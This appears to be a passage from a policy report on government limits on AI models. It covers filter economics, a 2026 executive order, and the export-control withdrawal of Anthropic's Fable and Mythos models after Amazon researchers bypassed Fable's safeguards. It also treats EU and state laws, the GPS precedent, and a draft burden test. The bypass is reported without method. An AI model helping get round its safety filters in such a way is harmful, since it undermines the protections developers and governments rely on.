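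Rules that apply to everyone can favor large companies too, depending on how much the costs grow with company size. If a good filter costs $20 million a year to build and test, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs affects companies more evenly, because a smaller company runs less computing. Anthropic, which wants third parties to judge developers' safety cases, suggests in its policy that those reviewers should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

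The race models complicate the case against incumbents. In these models, fewer competitors usually means less risk, and a company with a huge advantage can be careful without being overtaken. But neither model includes the higher prices and slower research that a dominant company might cause, or the danger of concentrating so much power in it, which was Howard's larger worry. Both also rely on the assumption that the leader would choose to use its advantage to improve safety once nobody could catch up.

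## Limits imposed by governments

In the earlier two-company example, each company made $15 million a year more by loosening its filter, whatever its rival did. A law that fined any company for loosening could remove this advantage. The fine would have to exceed $15 million a year if the regulator caught every violation, or $30 million if it caught only half. Both companies would then keep their filters and make $100 million each instead of $80 million, so they might welcome the law.

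The same law would do harm if the strict filters were not worth keeping. In the version of the example where looser filters are worth $150 million a year to each company's users, a law that keeps both filters strict costs society $100 million a year. Competition would have removed the strict filters, but a mandate keeps them in place until someone in government notices the problem and changes the rule.

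### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

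The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate. This provision reflects the models' benefit to defenders, but the order has no step for weighing that benefit against the danger before limiting a model.

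### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called the administration.

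Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

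Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The law firm finds some factual basis for the second, given the models' reported hacking skills, but no precedent for using it against every foreigner. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June.

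On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. He lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

### What Amazon's report showed

Nobody disputed that Fable had found software flaws for Amazon's researchers, but there was disagreement about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and previously known, and the company's later tests on weaker models support its view that Fable's answers added little danger.

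Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had mostly got Fable to do what defenders need, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She wrote that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic's new classifier showed that she was too pessimistic about fixing the bypass, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, as she had predicted.

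About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They conceded that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but added that the models "are not uniquely good at these tasks". That was true of the flaws in Amazon's report but less true of Mythos in general, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on networks.

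The government's side is harder to assess because officials mostly spoke anonymously. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the flaws Fable found were less dangerous than what a better bypass might release. A small bypass shows that a filter has a gap, but it is weak evidence that a larger one exists, and testers who had spent thousands of hours on Fable had not found a technique that worked across many kinds of attack.

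The report may have been only part of the reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. If the government mainly feared foreign access to Mythos, showing that a weaker model could match Fable's answers did not address that concern.

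### What the withdrawal cost and prevented

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. Legion, which has programmers in Canada, said it had instantly lost the latest tool at the center of its development. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that foreign leaders worried the United States could cut off their projects just as suddenly. That fear may have outlasted the controls, because a company that has lost a model once has a reason to build on a weaker one that nobody can withdraw.

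Cyber defenders also lost access to Mythos, although Anthropic had already vetted them and Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable. If Glasswing partners took two months to find their first 10,000 serious flaws, stopping similar work for two weeks would delay finding about 2,300.

No one has published an estimate of the total. Suppose Fable was worth $50 million a week more to its users than Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Then about 18 days without it would have cost them roughly $130 million. The withdrawal would have had to prevent 325 break-ins to break even at $400,000 per break-in, which seems very unlikely if attackers could get the same help from other models. If the government was instead trying to prevent a $20 billion attack, the withdrawal would have had to lower its probability by 0.65 percentage points. That is a large reduction for a danger that lasted less than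 three weeks, but someone with secret evidence of an imminent attack could believe it.

Anthropic also had options short of a total withdrawal. It could have kept Fable running with a crude temporary block on security work while it trained the new classifier, and kept Mythos available to the partners that the government trusted. The full withdrawal therefore probably prevented less additional harm than a comparison with doing nothing would suggest.

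There is no public evidence that an official compared the usefulness lost with the harm prevented. The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which concerns only harm, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

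The 2018 export control statute behind the letter requires the government, when it identifies an emerging technology to control, to consider whether other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. Officials may have discussed these questions in private. But the statute also exempts export controls from most of the procedures that apply to ordinary regulations, so officials had little need to explain their reasoning publicly.

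Some of the loss in usefulness continued after July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model restricted coding more than before, and Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8.

### Whether the testing framework is a licensing system

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, on the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8.

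The framework that the June order called for was ready at the start of August, but the White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Companies not invited to the briefings did not know its contents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis.

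Thirty days is a significant delay for this industry, more than a third of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The delay does less harm if the developer does its own final testing during the same month.

The framework excludes open-weight models. This keeps the government from interfering with a kind of model many researchers depend on. It also means a review could delay a closed model that the developer can still fix or withdraw, while an equally dangerous open one needs no review. So far, open models have been worse at hacking than closed ones, which makes the exclusion less serious for now.

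In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also argues, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company can hardly treat a government request as optional. Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start.

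The main evidence against calling this licensing is the text of the order and OpenAI's agreement to wait. No company is publicly known to have released a covered model over the government's objection, so nobody can be sure what would happen if one did. Still, an official told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so "licensing" seems a fair description for those models.

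Licensing may be justified if the models are dangerous enough. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers a government test that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold a sound basis for mandatory review. The larger problem is that this system lacks the protections of an ordinary license. A drug company can read the FDA's standards, learn why the agency rejected a drug, and appeal the decision. The James Madison Institute warns that without these protections, an administration could demand concessions unrelated to safety. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry now miss the regulation of the Biden years.

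### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union and two US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws are public and apply to every company above a stated size. "Operations" in the table means the number of calculations used to train the model.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules apply to | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Companies with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Roughly the same companies as in California |
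| Main duties | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
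| Required review | The Commission evaluates the Act at fixed intervals | A state agency reviews the law's definitions every year | A new state office reports every year |

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

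Both state laws make companies publish their plans, but neither limits what a model may do. California can also fine a company that breaks its plan. The threat of a fine could discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has less to violate. The fines are also small, and a $1 million penalty would not deter the companies in the two-company example, which gain $15 million a year by loosening their filters, though they could lose customers over a public violation.

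The EU has much stronger powers than either state, but it also gives companies more protection. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission normally has to give a company its reasons and a chance to respond before it acts. The Commission periodically evaluates the law as a whole, but neither the EU nor either state requires anyone to measure how much legitimate work a particular safeguard blocks, or to remove a safeguard once it does more harm than good. A developer could therefore comply fully with all three laws even if its filter blocked legitimate work by every virologist in Europe.

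### When the US government degraded GPS

Starting in 1990, the United States deliberately added errors to the GPS signal that civilian receivers used. The policy, called Selective Availability, was meant to stop enemies from using GPS to aim weapons at American targets. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors, so the same satellites provided two levels of accuracy, much as one set of weights now provides both Fable and Mythos.

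The government promised civilians accuracy within 100 meters 95% of the time, but the actual errors were usually smaller. At one test station, 95% of readings fell within 45 meters of the true position with the degradation on and within 6.3 meters after it ended. The degradation made the area a user had to search about 50 times as large, and it could easily make a driver appear to be on the wrong street.

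Users soon found ways around the limit. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard built a network of stations that did this for ships. One part of the government was therefore paying to correct errors that another part was adding. The limit also hindered the military. During the Gulf War, the armed forces had too few military receivers and bought civilian ones, so they switched the errors off.

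In 1996, President Clinton announced that he intended to end the policy of degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years, and that from 2000 the president would decide every year whether to continue it. He ended it in May 2000, the first year he had to decide. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region, and this narrower restriction replaced the one that burdened everybody. The government's assessments found that ending the policy would have little effect on national security.

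GPS is an encouraging precedent for scheduled reviews, but the US government had advantages there that it lacks with AI. It owned the satellites, so it could restore the deliberate errors in the civilian signal at any time, and it could jam the signal over one battlefield without affecting users elsewhere. It can't recall an open-weight model after release, and a hacking tool works the same way in every country.

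### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Some people want the government to approve advanced AI models before release, as it does with drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in 2024. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a license that depends on the results. Its main strength is that a company cannot sell the product until it has produced the evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, emphasized the same point in a report that year on lessons from the FDA. Before Congress required proof that drugs work, companies had little reason to run good trials, and much of what doctors now know about medicines is known because of that requirement.

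The FDA requires evidence of benefit as well as safety, while AI companies' safety frameworks mostly assess how dangerous a model is. A similar agency for AI could require a developer to show how much its filter reduces misuse and how much it hinders biologists. Such an agency might have found the problem with Fable's filter before patients started asking about ovarian cancer.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval system would fit AI without major changes. Developers can change a model every week, and their customers can build new products on it, whereas a drug is a fixed chemical. AI could also harm people other than the user in unforeseen ways. They suggest that governments start by improving tests and learning from lighter forms of regulation.

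Critics worry most about delay. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16 after a 1962 law required proof of effectiveness. Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs may have been useless, and that other countries also saw a decline. Delay may matter even more for AI. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. If an AI agency took that long to approve a closed model, open-weight models with similar hacking skills would probably be released first, since they have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones.

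Regulators also have a personal reason to be slow, because they get more blame for approving a bad product than for holding back a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

An AI regulator that is blamed more for harm than for lost usefulness would set its blocking threshold too low. Suppose the right policy is to block requests with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If officials feel the full blame for any harm but only a tenth of the blame for lost usefulness, they will set the threshold at about 1 in 100,000 and block many requests that are safe enough to answer.

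Officials are sometimes also blamed for being too strict. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988 and helped speed up its reviews. Carpenter's research found that the agency approved drugs faster when patients' groups were richer and the disease got more news coverage. Such pressure helps patients who can organize, but not others. In AI, officials can be blamed for letting China get ahead, which RANE lists as a risk of the administration's new limits.

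The June withdrawal fits this pattern. Users had tried Fable for three days, so they knew what they had lost. Security experts organized a letter, a customer sued, and the controls lasted 18 days. A delay before launch is easier to impose because nobody has used the model yet. A pre-release approval system would therefore need another way to make the losses visible.

### A draft burden test for AI

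The burden test in US drug law is a useful starting point, but a test for AI has to protect people who don't use it as well as those who do. The seven clauses below would apply to any limit a government puts on an AI model.

*1. Officials must name the specific serious harm they want to prevent, and the limit must fit it.* Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to say in June whether it was worried about Fable's answers to the public or about who had access to Mythos. A better filter would fit the first concern, and a shorter list of partners would fit the second. But an agency may be unable to explain a threat without revealing how it learned of it. A judge could review a classified explanation, though the public would then have to trust the judge.

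*2. Officials may count only marginal harm, and must test comparable models before they act.* Anthropic's tests on weaker models show that such testing is practical. But many small increases in harm could each be too small to justify a restriction, so officials would also need to track the total increase from a fixed baseline and respond to a large rise with a rule for the whole industry.

*3. Given that harm, the limit must not unduly burden legitimate users, particularly cyber defenders, medical researchers and people without the backing of a large institution.* Officials would publish the losses for each group, along with the break-even reduction, which is how much the limit would have to lower the chance of an attack to offset those losses. But they could justify almost any limit by assuming a bigger disaster. For the June withdrawal, assuming a $2 trillion attack instead of a $20 billion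 one would make the break-even reduction a hundred times smaller. Publishing the figure for several sizes of disaster would at least show how much it depends on this assumption.

*4. Officials must choose the least burdensome limit that would work.* They would have to consider blocking one kind of request, sending it to a weaker model or restricting it to verified users before withdrawing the whole model. But in an emergency, nobody may know whether a narrow limit works, and attackers can exploit whatever it fails to block while officials find out. This is a good reason to start with a wide limit, but only until officials have tested a narrower one.

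*5. In an emergency, officials may impose a limit first, but it ends after 14 days unless they renew it and give written reasons.* The June controls would have needed one renewal. An official who fears blame will nearly always find it safer to renew a limit than to let it end. Requiring a different official to approve each renewal might help a little, although that official would have the same incentive to renew.

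*6. All other limits come up for review every six months, and end unless officials show that they still pass the test.* Open models have recently taken about six months to catch up in hacking. The GPS policy ended the first time the president had to decide on it. But a successful limit may look unnecessary at every review, so officials would need evidence from red-teaming and from trials with the safeguards off.

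*7. The same limit must apply to every model with the same tested skill, and developers and users must be able to appeal to someone outside the agency.* Appeals would have to be fast, since the Commerce Department lifted its controls only a week after Legion sued. Equal treatment is harder to achieve. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but it can control an open-weight model only before release. To treat the two equally, it would have to review open models in advance, which is the kind of licensing that the June order disclaims.
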